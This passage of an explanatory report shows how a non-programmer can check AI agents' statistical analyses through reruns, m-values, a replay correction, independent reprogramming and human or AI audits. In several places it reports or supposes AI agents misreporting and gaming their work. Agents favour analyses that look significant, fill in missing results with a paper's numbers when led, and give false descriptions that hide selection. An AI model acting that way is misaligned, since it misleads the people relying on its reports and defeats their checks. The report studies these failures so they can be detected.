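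Reinhart and Rogoff admitted the formula error but disputed the other two criticisms, as CNN Money's *Reinhart & Rogoff respond to Herndon, Ash and Pollin critique* reports. Herndon and colleagues call the weighting arbitrary but accept that 19 similar years in Britain may not deserve 19 times the weight of one year in New Zealand. Someone who had commissioned this analysis could have found the missing countries without knowing any economics. To notice the weighting, they would have had to ask how the average was calculated. They would then have had to decide whether one bad year in New Zealand should count for a seventh of the answer.

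## What does running the analysis again reveal?

Counting rows and shuffling labels test one finished analysis. The head teacher can also repeat the work and compare the answers, and what she repeats matters a lot.

| What she repeats | What it can reveal | What it misses | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The saved script, on the same file | Reported numbers that the script doesn't produce | Any mistake in the script | Almost nothing |
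| The whole request, on the same file, in new sessions | How much the answer varies | Mistakes and choices that all the runs share | $17 for ten runs |
| The whole request, with many agents that log every analysis they try | Whether her result is unusual | Whether an unusual result is wrong | $100 |
| The whole request, on random parts of the file | Whether the agent favours an analysis when it looks good | Wrong code and wrong descriptions | Several hundred dollars or more |

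(The costs are based on the $1.68 per run that Miao and colleagues reported.)

Running the saved script again on the same data should give exactly the same numbers, unless the script uses random numbers. This is called computational reproducibility. If the report gives +5 and the script prints +2, the report is wrong. Rerunning the script won't reveal mistakes in the script itself. For example, a script that wrongly reads 999 as a score will print −7.3 every time. To find out whether the agent could just as easily have given a different answer, the user has to repeat the whole request.

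### The same request, ten times

In *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*, Cui and Alexander (2026) repeatedly gave language models the same task. The models had to combine 12 yearly files of public appointments in the Canadian province of New Brunswick, identify who had been reappointed, and calculate each department's reappointment rate. They then had to test whether that rate was related to the number of appointments and draw a chart. The instructions were about as detailed as those a manager might give a junior analyst.

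The experiment used six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Each received the instructions either all at once or one step at a time, at four settings of "temperature", which controls how often a model picks less likely words. The models made ten attempts at each combination, for a total of 480.

The estimated relationship varied in size, and sometimes in direction, even between runs with the same model, instructions and settings. Setting the temperature to zero, which makes a model choose its most likely words, did not guarantee identical results. Most runs showed no clear relationship, which matched a human analyst's result, but a few produced estimates that someone could have reported as significant.

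The estimates formed clusters, which suggests that the models analysed the data in a few distinct ways. These mostly differed in how the data was prepared. For example, the way a script sorted tied records determined which one counted as a first appointment and which as a reappointment. Scripts also differed in whether they kept records with no organisation name, and some left out whole files. A report might easily not mention such small choices.

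Cui and Alexander recommend running an analysis several times independently, using models from at least two providers, and looking at the spread of the results. They tested only one task on one dataset, and the models wrote their code without seeing its output. An agent that inspects its output might notice a missing file. But agents that could inspect the data also disagreed in the red-card and fund-trade experiments, so the advice probably applies to them too.

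### Why one provider is not enough

The best evidence for using a second provider comes from Gao and Xiao, whose 150 Claude agents disagreed about whether trading had grown because some counted shares and others counted dollars. The agents that counted dollars typically found growth of 6.1% a year, while those that counted shares found a fall of 4.6%.

The researchers gave the same task to 35 Codex agents, and 34 of them measured trading by counting shares. The middle half of their estimates spanned only 1.7 percentage points, compared with 10.7 for the Claude agents. Someone who used only Codex could have run the analysis 35 times, seen near-perfect agreement that trading was falling, and never learned that the other common measure showed it rising.

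Agents can also tend to use different methods when they run on different models from the same provider. To assess market efficiency, 87% of the agents running on Claude Sonnet used one family of measures, while every agent running on Claude Opus used another. Ten runs with one model may therefore show less variety than five runs with each of two models.

Some choices never appear, however many agents one runs. All 150 Claude agents fitted a trend line, while 58% of the human teams in Menkveld's finance study had averaged the changes from one period to the next. Gao and Xiao point out that their instructions to the agents may have encouraged the trend line. Either way, another 150 runs would probably not have produced the averaging method.

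The runs also need to be independent. When Gao and Xiao showed each agent the five top-rated reports, the estimates moved much closer together within the measures that agents converged on, but largely because the agents copied. For trading volume, 87% of the agents that had measured it in dollars switched to shares, and 68% of those that had measured it in shares switched to dollars. The head teacher therefore learns very little if she shows one agent another's answer and it then agrees.

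### How unusual is the result?

If the reruns disagree, the head teacher might want to know whether her original result is typical of them or an outlier. Miao and colleagues propose a number for this, called the m-value (short for "multiverse value"). It compares a reported result with a reference set of other acceptable analyses of the same data:

m = 2 × the smaller of these two shares: the reference analyses with a result at or below the reported one, and those with a result at or above it.

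Suppose the head teacher's report gives a result of +5, and 3 of the 60 analyses in the reference set give +5 or more. That is 5% of the set, so m is 2 × 0.05, or 0.10. The doubling allows for unusually low results as well as unusually high ones, just as an ordinary p-value counts differences in both directions. The m-value measures how unusual a result is among different analyses of the same data, whereas a p-value measures how surprising it would be if the data varied and the analysis stayed the same.

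A small reference set gives only a rough estimate. With 60 independent analyses, the standard error of that 5% is nearly 3 percentage points, so the m-value could easily have been 0.05 or 0.15. With only ten analyses, one as extreme as hers would give an m-value of 0.20.

Miao and colleagues built a much larger reference set for the question about immigration and support for welfare, using the 4,392 models that passed review in their experiment with assigned beliefs. They call this method the Agentic Bootstrap. The set cost about $100 to build, and readers can compare any number of reported results on that question with it.

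The middle 95% of the agents' z-statistics ran from −5.3 to 2.9, so acceptable analyses of the same data included both strongly significant negative results and significant positive ones. The middle 95% of the estimated effects covered a range 2.8 times as wide as the average analysis's own 95% interval, so a reader with only one of those reports would have thought the answer was much more certain than it was.

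The researchers then compared 897 analyses by 42 human teams with this set. If the human analyses had been random draws from it, 5% would have had an m-value below 0.05, but 13.5% did. The share was 40% among the statistically significant human results and 16.7% among the agents' own significant results.

Miao and colleagues see this as a sign of substantial selective reporting by the human teams. They may be right, but honest analysts could also look extreme if they used methods missing from the agents' reference set. About 20% of the human analyses used types of model that the agents never tried, and agents in other experiments have explored a narrower range of methods than people.

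An m-value depends on who or what produced the reference set. Suppose the head teacher added 60 analyses to her set, all from agents that expect tutoring to work, and 15 of them gave +5 or more. Then 18 of the 120 analyses would give a result at least as high as hers, and the m-value would rise from 0.10 to 0.30, although neither her data nor her analysis had changed.

Swapping the agents made less difference in practice. When Miao and colleagues rebuilt their set with Codex, 93% of the human results stayed on the same side of the 0.05 threshold. But they caution that this number depends on the agents, beliefs and prompts, and that repeating the procedure may not reproduce it. Newer models also did not follow the assigned beliefs when Gunsilius and colleagues tried them, so assigning beliefs may no longer be a good way to make agents explore different methods.

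The bigger problem for the head teacher is that an unusual result may be the right one. Suppose 59 of the 60 reference analyses drop the leavers, and only one keeps every pupil who started. Her correct result of +2 would be at the bottom, with an m-value of about 0.03, and the +5 that answers the wrong question would look ordinary. An AI reviewer might remove unsuitable analyses, but it could well keep these 59, because dropping the leavers is a defensible way to answer a different question.

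### Would the agent have reported this analysis anyway?

An ordinary-looking result can still have been picked because it was significant. Gunsilius and colleagues published a way to measure this in November 2026. They keep the agent and the request the same and change the data, to see whether the agent's choice of analysis depends on how good the results look. It works like this:

1. Run the agent on the full data. It reports an analysis with a p-value, called u, and leaves behind the script that produced it.
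2. Draw many random subsets of the records and run that script, unchanged, on each one.
3. Sort the subsets into two groups. A subset is favourable if the script gives a p-value of u or less, and unfavourable if it gives a higher one.
4. Start fresh copies of the agent, each with the original request and one subset. Nothing should tell them that they are repeating an earlier job.
5. When a copy has finished, ask it to describe its analysis. Then show it the original description and ask whether the two are the same, meaning the same model, outcome and population, and the same hypothesis.
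6. Work out how often the copies chose the original analysis. Call the rate a1 for favourable subsets and a0 for unfavourable ones.

If the agent would have chosen the analysis regardless of the result, a1 and a0 should be about equal. If it is more likely to choose the analysis when the result is significant, a1 will be higher.

The two rates are enough to correct the p-value. Suppose the agent reported a p-value of 0.03 and chose the same analysis in 60% of the favourable subsets and 25% of the unfavourable ones. Across 10,000 datasets in which tutoring has no effect, a valid p-value would be 0.03 or less in 3%, or 300. The agent would report this analysis in 60% of those 300, or 180, and in 25% of the other 9,700, or 2,425. Of these 2,605 reports, 180 (6.9%) would have a p-value of 0.03 or less, so the corrected p-value is 0.069.

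The general formula does the same calculation:

corrected p = (u × a1) / (u × a1 + (1 − u) × a0)

With these numbers, the corrected p-value is 0.018 / (0.018 + 0.2425), or 0.069, so the result is no longer significant under the usual rule. If a1 and a0 had been equal, they would have cancelled out and left the p-value at 0.03. If the agent had never chosen the analysis in an unfavourable subset, the corrected p-value would be 1, because an agent that reports an analysis only when it looks good would have produced a good-looking result whether or not there was an effect.

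The effect on real findings varied. For the immigration analysis whose p-value rose from 0.012 to 0.030, the agent made the same choice in 79 of 500 favourable subsets and 32 of 500 unfavourable ones. Its m-value was 0.23, so the result was quite typical of the analyses that agents tried, even though the agent was more likely to lead with it when it was significant. For the fast-food data, the correction raised a p-value from 0.025 to 0.043. Because the number of reruns was limited, the corrected value could have been as high as 0.052, so the researchers no longer counted the result as significant.

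### How well the correction works

Gunsilius and colleagues tested the correction on simulated data from an imaginary scheme to help people find work. The data covered 2,000 participants and nine outcomes, such as employment, debt and health, each measured after 6 and 12 months. The scheme had no effect on any outcome, yet four agents reported a significant finding on these data between 54% and 98% of the time. The researchers applied the correction to the agent with the highest rate, GPT-6-Luna.

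| Data | Significant by the agent's own p-value | Significant after correction | Significant with a test planned in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated scheme, no effect | 98% | 5.1% | 5% expected |
| Three real studies altered to have no effect | 97.1% | 5.9% | 5% expected |
| Scheme raises employment by 6.2 percentage points | 100% | 49.5% | 78.8% |
| Scheme raises employment by 9.6 percentage points | 100% | 87.9% | 99.0% |

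The correction brought the rate of false findings down to about where it should be, partly because the researchers counted a finding as not significant when the correction gave no answer. This happened in 19 of the 99 simulated datasets with no effect, where none of the reruns chose the original analysis again, so there were no rates to compare. Counting these findings as not significant is a sensible precaution, but a principal could still pay for 640 reruns and get no answer.

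The corrected test also missed real effects. A test planned in advance found the smaller effect on employment 79% of the time, while the corrected test reported a significant result about half the time. This was partly because the agent occasionally picked an outcome that the scheme didn't affect. People who know what they want to measure will usually do better to write a plan than to let the agent search and then correct for the search.

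The agent's own corrections for multiple tests are a poor substitute for a correction based on reruns. On the fast-food data, GPT-6.1-Sol had raised its p-value to 0.70, while the correction based on reruns gave 0.053. The number of tests the agent counted also varied between runs, from 6 to 194 on random subsets of the same data. Among 49 simulated datasets with a real effect, the agent's reports still treated 30 of the effects as significant, compared with 39 for the correction based on reruns.

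This correction is impractical for the head teacher. The simulations that gave the 5.1% used 640 reruns for each finding, which would cost over $1,000 at $1.68 a run. Her file is also too small. In the simulations, each subset contained a tenth of the records, which for her would be 20 pupils, perhaps two of them leavers. The method is better suited to a company with 100,000 customer records and an important decision to make.

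### The correction assumes an honest and accurate agent

Even a company with plenty of data and money would have to rely on an assumption that Gunsilius and colleagues call "Trust your agent". They assume that the code does the analysis correctly, that the agent describes the analysis accurately, and that the agent can tell whether two descriptions refer to the same analysis. They argue that people who trust an agent to carry out an analysis should also be able to trust its explanation. They say their guarantee does not cover coding errors or inaccurate reports.

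That position is reasonable for a statistician, who can open the script and check, but it leaves most of the problem unsolved for someone who can't read code.

In the earlier case, the code treats the eight absent pupils' zeros as scores. The fresh copies make the same mistake in every subset, whether or not the result looks good. The rates a1 and a0 are therefore about equal, and the correction doesn't change the p-value. The head teacher would see a spurious gain of more than 7 points and be reassured that the agent hadn't selected it.

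The same happens if the agent always drops the leavers. Its choice doesn't depend on the result, so there is no selection to correct, and the p-value for the +5 stays below 0.001. The correction works as intended, but she still doesn't have an answer to her question.

A false description can do more harm, because it can hide the selection. The agent might report a p-value of 0.03 from an analysis without the leavers. As in the example above, it drops them in 60% of the favourable subsets and 25% of the unfavourable ones, but it always writes that it compared all the tutored pupils with all the untutored ones. The descriptions match every time, so the recorded rates are both 100% and the corrected p-value stays at 0.03. With accurate descriptions, it would have been 0.069.

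Gunsilius and colleagues suggest having a stronger model check the matches when a weaker model does the analysis, and they did this for the fast-food data. But the stronger model compared what the copies had declared about their analyses, so it could have missed a declaration that didn't fit the code. The head teacher would first need some other reason to believe that the declaration fits the code.

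### Which choice made the difference?

Knowing that the reruns disagree is more useful if the head teacher can find out why. She can compare the reports from a few runs herself, but comparing hundreds requires a tool.

*ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026) describes a system that reads the code of many analyses and maps the choices in it. The system found 317 separate choices in 223 analyses of the red-card question, 204 by AI agents and 19 by human teams. Most choices came up in only a few analyses. Only 17 came up in at least a quarter of the analyses and were also properly contested.

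The choice most strongly associated with the verdict was how to calculate the standard error. This fits what happened among the human teams, where two estimates of the same size could lead to different verdicts. Someone without statistical training would struggle to judge this choice. In analyses set aside for testing, the choices on the map together predicted about 29% of the variation in verdicts and only 8% of the variation in the estimates (on a logarithmic scale), so a map like this leaves most of the disagreement unexplained. It also can't prove that a choice caused a difference, because analysts who make one choice often make certain others too.

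Balaji and colleagues also compared the code with the written reports and found that 7% to 9% of the decisions in the code were missing from the reports. This figure is uncertain, because it roughly doubled in one comparison when a different model read the analyses. Still, two reports can match on every point the head teacher can compare while the analyses behind them differ in a decision that neither report mentions.

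Making the map cost $804, not counting the original analyses. Repeating the final grouping on identical input gave between 281 and 317 choices, although the common ones were stable. Nobody has yet tested whether the map helps people. The viewer shows which choices account for most of the variation but not which option pushes the result up or down, so a reader has to pick the option that makes sense. The head teacher could easily copy this by deciding whether to count the leavers before she looks at which answer gives the bigger gain.

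Gao and Xiao found in a pilot that many independent agents mostly rediscover the same choices, so they instead had one agent list the possible choices for a published study. A second agent rejected the invalid options before anybody had seen a result. A third ran the remaining combinations, and a fourth checked the third agent's code. This is a multiverse analysis like the eight-row table for the tutoring data, except that agents do the work.

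They tried it on ten papers from a management journal and got 1,755 estimates. The cost was between $28 and $96 per paper, with a median of $56, and the agents typically worked for about three hours. The results varied enormously. For two papers, none of the valid analyses gave a significant result in the published direction. For the main results of two others, 67% and 78% did. In general the direction of an effect held up better than its significance. (The researchers chose some of the papers deliberately, so these figures don't describe the journal as a whole.)

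A high share of supporting analyses doesn't prove a conclusion. For another paper, 91 of the 192 analyses (47%) supported the conclusion, which made it look fairly robust. But 90 of those 91 also found an "effect" before the event that was supposed to cause it, so they probably weren't measuring the effect the paper claimed.

The list of choices depends on which model makes it. When Gao and Xiao repeated the whole process with a model from another provider, the overall verdict was the same for six of the ten papers. For three of the others, the two models differed in how they tested for significance. For the fourth, the second model's list did not include adjusting for a trend that was already under way, and 46% of its analyses supported the paper, compared with 10% of the first model's. Gao and Xiao recommend combining lists from several models.

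A non-programmer could ask an agent for a small version of this, about the size of the head teacher's eight-row table. The head teacher would still have to judge whether the listed options answer her question, and a mistake in a shared step would affect every row.

### What the head teacher can learn from ten runs

The most practical way to do this is to run her original request ten times, five with each of two providers. Each run should start in a fresh session with a clean copy of the file and no access to the other answers. Each time, she should ask the agent for the same facts: how many pupils it counted in each group, the difference between the groups and its uncertainty, whether it adjusted for anything, and how it treated missing scores.

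Her results might look like this:

| Number of runs | Tutored pupils | Untutored pupils | Adjusted for last year's scores | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 99 | No | +2.0 |
| 1 | 100 | 99 | Yes | +1.4 |
| 3 | 80 | 99 | No | +5.0 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | No | −7.3 |

She can see without any code that the leavers explain most of the disagreement. She can also see that one run counted a pupil who has no score, so she has reason to open the spreadsheet and look for a strange value.

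Averaging the ten answers would be a mistake. The average, +1.9, is close to +2 only because three answers to a different question happen to offset one serious error. Counting votes is no better. Most of these runs kept the leavers, but if seven had dropped them, that wouldn't have changed which pupils she wanted to know about. Once she has decided which pupils to include, she can write that into her request and run the analysis again, and the answers should vary less.

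Ten runs will reveal most of the common alternatives but often miss rare ones. If an agent makes a particular choice in 20% of its runs, that choice has a 67% chance of appearing at least once in five runs and an 89% chance in ten. If the agent makes it in 10% of runs, the chance in ten runs is only 65%. A choice that no agent makes won't appear however many times the analysis is run.

Agreement between runs doesn't prove the result is right either, since ten runs that all treat 999 as a score will all give −7.3. Using a second provider helps only partly, because different models can make the same mistake. The range check on her spreadsheet takes a minute and would catch this error, which even a hundred more runs might not reveal.

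She could also try a rough version of the replay on random halves of her file, to see whether the agent drops the leavers more often when that makes tutoring look good. But a few reruns would be weak evidence. If the agent dropped the leavers in 6 of 10 halves where doing so favoured tutoring and in 2 of 10 where it didn't, a gap at least that large would turn up about 17% of the time by chance. The 20 shuffled copies are a more direct test for the same money.

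Finally, rerunning an analysis gives her a new way to fool herself. If she runs the request ten times and shows the governors only the +5, she has reported selectively herself. The replay correction wouldn't detect this, because it measures only the agent's choices under a fixed request. She should decide how many runs to do before she starts, and show the governors every result.

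## Can a human expert or a second AI audit the code instead?

None of the checks so far require reading the code. The head teacher could also pay a statistician or ask a second AI agent to read it. Either might catch an error that no count or rerun would reveal. But trained people miss most errors when they are short of time. AI agents have become very good at reproducing a result, but there is much less evidence that they notice when the result is wrong.

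### What human audits have found

The SCORE programme, which involved 865 researchers, tested how reliable published social science findings are. According to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026), the data were available for only 24% of a sample of 600 papers. Analysts repeated the original analysis for 143 papers and got exactly the reported results for 54% of them, and at least roughly the same results for 74%. These figures were 77% and 91% when the analysts had both the original data and the code, and 11% and 38% when they had to rebuild the dataset from public sources.

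These figures come from *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioural sciences* by Miske, Abatayo and colleagues, who warn that a mismatch doesn't prove a finding wrong. The auditor may have used slightly different data or made a mistake. A match doesn't prove the finding right either, because the method may be invalid or the researchers may have picked the result from many.

A mass reproduction project led by the economist Abel Brodeur found coding errors in a quarter of recent papers from twelve leading journals in economics and political science. *REPRO-Bench* (2025) notes that this count excludes minor problems such as missing packages, and that many of the papers had several errors.

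Some errors hardly change the result. The faulty formula in Reinhart and Rogoff's spreadsheet, for example, changed their average by only 0.3 percentage points. Other errors create a false finding. In *There must be an error here! Experimental evidence on coding errors' biases*, Ferman and Finamor (2025) gave applicants for World Bank research positions test scores from an imaginary teaching programme. The notes supplied with the data explained that 99 meant a missing score. The programme had no effect, but anyone who treated the 99s as real scores would find a significant gain or loss, depending on which version of the data they received.

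Only about 8% of the applicants who had shown they could run a regression handled the 99s correctly in the first question. Ferman and Finamor estimate that an unexpected loss made people about 1.4 percentage points more likely to notice the error than an expected gain did, but the difference is only borderline significant. The applicants were analysing data, not auditing someone else's work, so an auditor looking for errors would probably do better. Still, almost all the applicants had a master's degree or were studying for one, and the error was nearly the same as the head teacher's 999.

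An auditor who only reruns a script can confirm that it produces the reported numbers, but won't learn whether other defensible choices would have changed the result. In *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research*, Gao and Xiao (2026) had AI agents try to reproduce the main estimates of 324 finance and accounting papers and then vary the analytic choices behind them. The agents reproduced the main estimate for 42% of the papers that claimed an effect. Even for those reproduced papers, an average of only 41% of the defensible analyses found an effect in the published direction with a p-value below 0.10. In about one paper in six, a single choice decided whether the claim held.

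### Writing the program twice

Clinical trials often use a stricter check for their most important results, called independent double programming. A statistician writes a specification that defines every variable, exclusion and calculation. Two programmers then write separate programs from it, the second without looking at the first one's code. They compare the outputs automatically, value by value, and investigate every difference until they know its cause. Because this adds a lot of work, companies may check the other results more lightly.

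Suppose two programmers work from the head teacher's plan, and one gets −7.3 while the other gets +2. The plan already specifies which pupils to include and how to compare them, so reasonable differences in method can't explain the gap. Either one program has an error or the programmers understood a sentence in the plan differently. When ten agents each run a vague request, differences between their results are harder to interpret, because each agent also picks its own method.

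Double programming doesn't test the plan itself. If the plan tells both programmers to drop the leavers, they will agree on +5.

AI agents make the second program much cheaper. Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026), in *Read the Paper, Write the Code*, gave agents the data from 48 social science papers and a description of the methods, but not the original code, the paper or its results. People had already confirmed that all 48 papers could be reproduced. The best system, which ran on GPT-5.4, got the same sign as the original for 91% of the estimates it produced, and more than 80% fell within the original's margin of error (1.96 standard errors). The weakest system matched the sign 75% of the time, only modestly better than the 68% an agent would have got by always guessing "positive".

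Many of the mismatches came from gaps in the papers. One dataset recorded political parties as numbers, and the paper didn't specify that 200 meant the Democrats. An agent that assumed the Democrats were 100 got a result further from the published one than an agent that assumed 200. The head teacher can expect her own plan to have similar gaps, and a second program is a good way to find them.

But a mismatch doesn't show which program is wrong, or even that the agents understood the plan differently. When Kohler and colleagues ran the same agent on the same paper again, between 25% and 32% of the estimates they compared differed by more than 1.96 times the original standard error. They also asked an AI to explain the mismatches, and people checked a sample of 53. The people confirmed that 49 were meaningful differences, but they agreed with the AI about the source of only 33 of those and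 were unsure about another 10. If a second agent tells the head teacher that the first one made a mistake, she should take the disagreement seriously but not assume that the second agent has explained it correctly.

### The replication games

Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026) compared human and AI auditors in *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*. They randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams at seven "AI replication games" in 2024. Each team had seven hours to reproduce selected results from a published study, find errors in its code and data, and run up to two new robustness checks.

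The human-only teams couldn't use AI, while the AI-assisted teams could use ChatGPT as much as they liked. Members of the AI-led teams were not allowed to read the article or look at the data or code. They had to upload everything to ChatGPT and follow its guidance. If ChatGPT couldn't run the code it wrote, they could run it on their own computers.

| | Human-only | AI-assisted | AI-led |
|---|---|---|---|
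| Teams | 33 | 35 | 35 |
| Reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Average minutes to reproduce them | 82 | 93 | 180 |
| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| Proposed two good robustness checks | 88% | 86% | 63% |

Human-only teams found more than twice as many major errors as AI-assisted teams, a statistically significant difference. A major error was one that could in theory affect the study's claims, such as a mistake in the outcome variable. The teams did not differ significantly in the number of minor errors they found. Nobody knows exactly why the teams with ChatGPT found fewer major errors, but they may have left some of the reading to it. In later interviews, participants from these teams said they had still needed human expertise to find subtle errors.

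Like the head teacher, the AI-led teams knew only what an AI told them about the code. Their members were trained researchers who knew what to ask for and could recognise an odd answer, so a person without that training might have done worse. But the teams used GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which are far behind the agents of late 2026, so the 37% is now mainly of historical interest.

The results for human auditors are less likely to be out of date, but they are also discouraging. The organisers already knew of coding errors in some of the studies, and the teams missed an average of 85% of them. After adjustment for differences between teams, the AI-led teams missed about 15 percentage points more than the human-only teams, which implies that even the human-only teams missed close to four fifths. They had other tasks to do in the same seven hours and received no bonus for finding errors, so a paid auditor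 might find more.

Before the events, the organisers reproduced all the selected results themselves, with only small fixes such as new file paths. Code with known errors can therefore still return exactly the published numbers.

Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues cite an average cost of about $365 to reproduce one study from a leading economics journal. The American Economic Association spends about $750 per article on its data checks. A deeper audit takes much longer, and human teams in one large project spent an average of 13 active days reproducing an article and testing its robustness, according to Gao and Xiao.

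The head teacher's script may be only a hundred lines long, so a statistician could probably read it in an hour or two. She should pay for that reading and not for a rerun, which she can do herself. It would help to give the statistician her plan and ask specific questions, such as how the script treats missing scores and which pupils it leaves out. As the 99s show, an expert may not check these things without a reason to.

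### What agents could do by 2026

Agents have since become much better at reproducing results. Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, built SocSci-Repro-Bench, a test based on 54 papers, with 221 tasks such as finding a particular estimate. Agents received the original code and data, with the names of the papers and researchers removed, and worked without human help. Claude Code, running on Claude Opus 4.6, completed 93.4% of the tasks correctly, and Codex, running on GPT-5.3-Codex, completed 62.1%. Claude Code got every task right for 78% of the papers and Codex for 36%. Codex often failed because it couldn't get old code to run.

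These scores don't measure how well agents find errors. Apart from ten tasks, the researchers included only results they had already reproduced by hand. Those ten lacked some of the necessary data or code, so the right answer was that nobody could reproduce the result from the files. The researchers tried these tasks under different conditions, with three runs of each.

| What the agent received | Correct on the ten impossible tasks: Claude Code | Codex |
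|---|---|---|
| The files only | 100% | 100% |
| The files and the published paper | 63% | 90% |
| The files, the paper and a leading request | 70% | 60% |

The leading request told the agent to explore defensible alternatives and select the results closest to the paper's. When the agents got these tasks wrong, they often filled in missing results with numbers from the paper.

The leading request clearly lowered Codex's score. It made little difference to Claude Code, whose score had already fallen once it could read the paper. Alizadeh and colleagues compare Claude Code's 70% with the 100% it scored without the paper, which makes the request look more harmful than it was. Both agents scored 100% until they could see the expected answer, though the exact percentages are uncertain with only ten tasks.

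On the full set of tasks, the paper and the leading request slightly improved Claude Code's score and raised Codex's from 62% to 74%, mainly because Codex gave up less often. Someone who looked only at the overall score would have concluded that the request was a good idea.

The head teacher's data aren't in any published paper, but the first agent's report could have the same effect as one. If she gives a second agent the spreadsheet, the script and a report with a result of +5, she reveals the number she expects. If the second agent can't reproduce +5, it might look for a version of the analysis that produces it.

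Shah, Hopfgartner and Bleier (2026), in *Automating Computational Reproducibility in Social Science*, added errors to the code of five studies, producing 130 broken versions. Agents restored the original results in 69% to 96% of cases, depending on the agent and the difficulty. However, this tested repair, and the errors included missing packages, wrong file paths and absent functions, which usually stop a script or leave an obvious gap. A script that reads the missing-data code 999 as a score still runs, so an agent has no error message to start from.

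### What a second AI needs to see

A second agent can catch a fault only if it has material that would reveal it. In the experiment with assigned beliefs, for example, the reviewers who passed most of the slanted analyses had only a summary of each one.

| Fault | What the second agent needs |
|---|---|
| Implementation error | The script and the original spreadsheet |
| Unsuitable method | The head teacher's question and the script |
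| Selective reporting | The run log |
| Undisclosed change | Her instructions, the script and the report |
| Report that does not match the output | The report and a fresh run of the script |

The head teacher should export the run log from the software if she can. If she asks the first agent to write down what it did, she will get another report, which could leave out the same things as the first.

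The second agent needs the report to find a mismatch, but knowing the reported result may bias it. She can avoid this by first giving a fresh session her plan, the spreadsheet and the script, without any results. She asks it to list every place where the script drops, changes or combines records, and to state what the script produces. After it has finished, she gives it the report and the log and asks it to list every difference from its own findings.

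The wording matters too, because "Check that tutoring raised scores by 5 points" reveals to the agent what she expects. She can avoid this by asking, "What does this script produce, and where does it depart from my plan?"

Splitting the audit into separate jobs helps. In *The Replication Engine*, Brodeur and Barbarioli propose a system for journals in which one agent checks that the code produces the reported results, another looks for errors in the code and data, and a third tests robustness. They suggest a $10 million pilot that would check 15,000 papers in three years. That is about $670 per paper, not much less than the American Economic Association already spends, although the pilot would also pay for building the system. There are no results yet, but the division makes sense for the head teacher as well. If she asks one agent "Is this analysis correct?", it might rerun the script, get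 +5 and answer yes without looking for errors in the code or data.

She should also ask for evidence that she can check without code, so that she doesn't have to decide which of two agents to believe. A warning that "missing values may affect the results" isn't much use to her. If the agent writes that the script counts the 999 in row 143 as a test score, she can open the spreadsheet and look. If it writes that the script leaves out twenty pupils, she can ask for their names.

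### Why two checkers can miss the same errors

Two checkers that each miss 30% of errors will usually miss more than 9% as a pair. The 9% figure (0.3 × 0.3) assumes that the second checker is no more likely to miss an error when the first has missed it, but in practice some errors are harder for everyone to find.

Suppose there are 100 errors. Sixty are easy to catch, and each checker misses 10% of them. The other 40 are hard, and each checker misses 60% of them.

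| Errors | Number | Missed by each checker | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 60 | 6 | 0.6 |
| Hard | 40 | 24 | 14.4 |
| Total | 100 | 30 | 15 |

Each checker still misses 30% of the errors overall, and both miss 15%. They overlap this much even though neither copies the other and their misses are unrelated among errors of the same difficulty. If they also share habits, such as never questioning a zero in a column of scores, the overlap will be larger.

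More generally, if each checker misses a share m of the errors, and r is the correlation between their misses, then

share missed by both = m² + r × m × (1 − m)

With m = 0.3, this is 0.09 + 0.21r. A correlation of 0 gives 9%, and 0.5 gives 19.5%. A correlation of 1 gives 30%, in which case the second checker adds nothing.

Language models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models from the same provider had more similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even across providers. The 60% can't be used as r in the formula because it measures how often two wrong answers match, not how often both models are wrong. Test questions also differ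 from code audits, but the result is still a good reason not to count on the 9%.

A different provider is still worth using for the second agent, since leniency towards the same model's work is hard to rule out, as it was for Bertran and colleagues' auditor. A human expert may complement an AI checker better than another AI would, since people probably miss somewhat different things than AIs do. If the head teacher uses both, it seems wise for the statistician to read the script before seeing the AI's findings, given how the AI-assisted teams did in the replication games.

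### Testing a checker with planted errors

A report of "no errors found" means little unless you know what share of errors the checker usually misses. Suppose one script in four has an important error, as in the journal papers, and the checker never raises a false alarm. If it misses 30% of the faulty scripts, then out of 100 scripts it will pass, on average, 7.5 faulty ones and 75 sound ones, so a script that passes has a 9% chance of being faulty. If the checker misses 85%, like the average team in the replication games, the chance is 22%, hardly lower than the 25% before the audit.

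The head teacher can estimate the checker's miss rate by planting errors. She asks one agent to make 20 copies of a script, each with a different error, such as a filter that drops some pupils or a merge that shifts the rows. The agent also lists the errors in plain language, and she keeps the list to herself. Each error must change the result without causing an error message, which she can confirm herself by having each copy run and comparing its result with the original's. She then mixes in ten unaltered copies and gives each of the 30 scripts to a fresh session of the checker, with the same request she would use for a real audit.

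Afterwards she compares the findings with her list. She should count a hit only if the checker identified the planted error, since otherwise a checker that flags every script would seem to catch every error. The unaltered copies show how often it raises false alarms. But if it reports the same problem in several of them, she should investigate, because the original script may have a real error.

Planting 20 errors gives only a rough estimate of a checker's miss rate. If the checker finds 14, the estimate is 30%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 54%. A checker that misses 14% of errors still has about a 5% chance of finding all 20.

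She can also give the same copies to a second checker to measure the overlap directly. If each checker misses six of the 20 errors and four of those are the same, the pair has missed four, or 20%. She doesn't need to know the correlation or assume that the checkers are independent.

At Miao and colleagues' price of $1.68 per run, 30 audits would cost about $50 per checker. That is a lot of trouble for one spreadsheet, but it could be worthwhile for a school network or a company that has agents produce the same kind of report every month. Planting errors in the data instead of the code is easier. The head teacher can change one score to 999 in a copy of her spreadsheet, enter another pupil twice, and see whether the checker reports either error.

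The main weakness of the test is that planted errors may be easier to find than real ones. An agent tends to plant the kinds of errors that agents know about, so a checker built on the same model may recognise them. Unsuitable methods are also hard to plant, because a method's suitability depends on what the head teacher wants to know. She can make the test more realistic by keeping all the faulty scripts she comes across, including the one that read 999 as a score, and trying each new checker on them.
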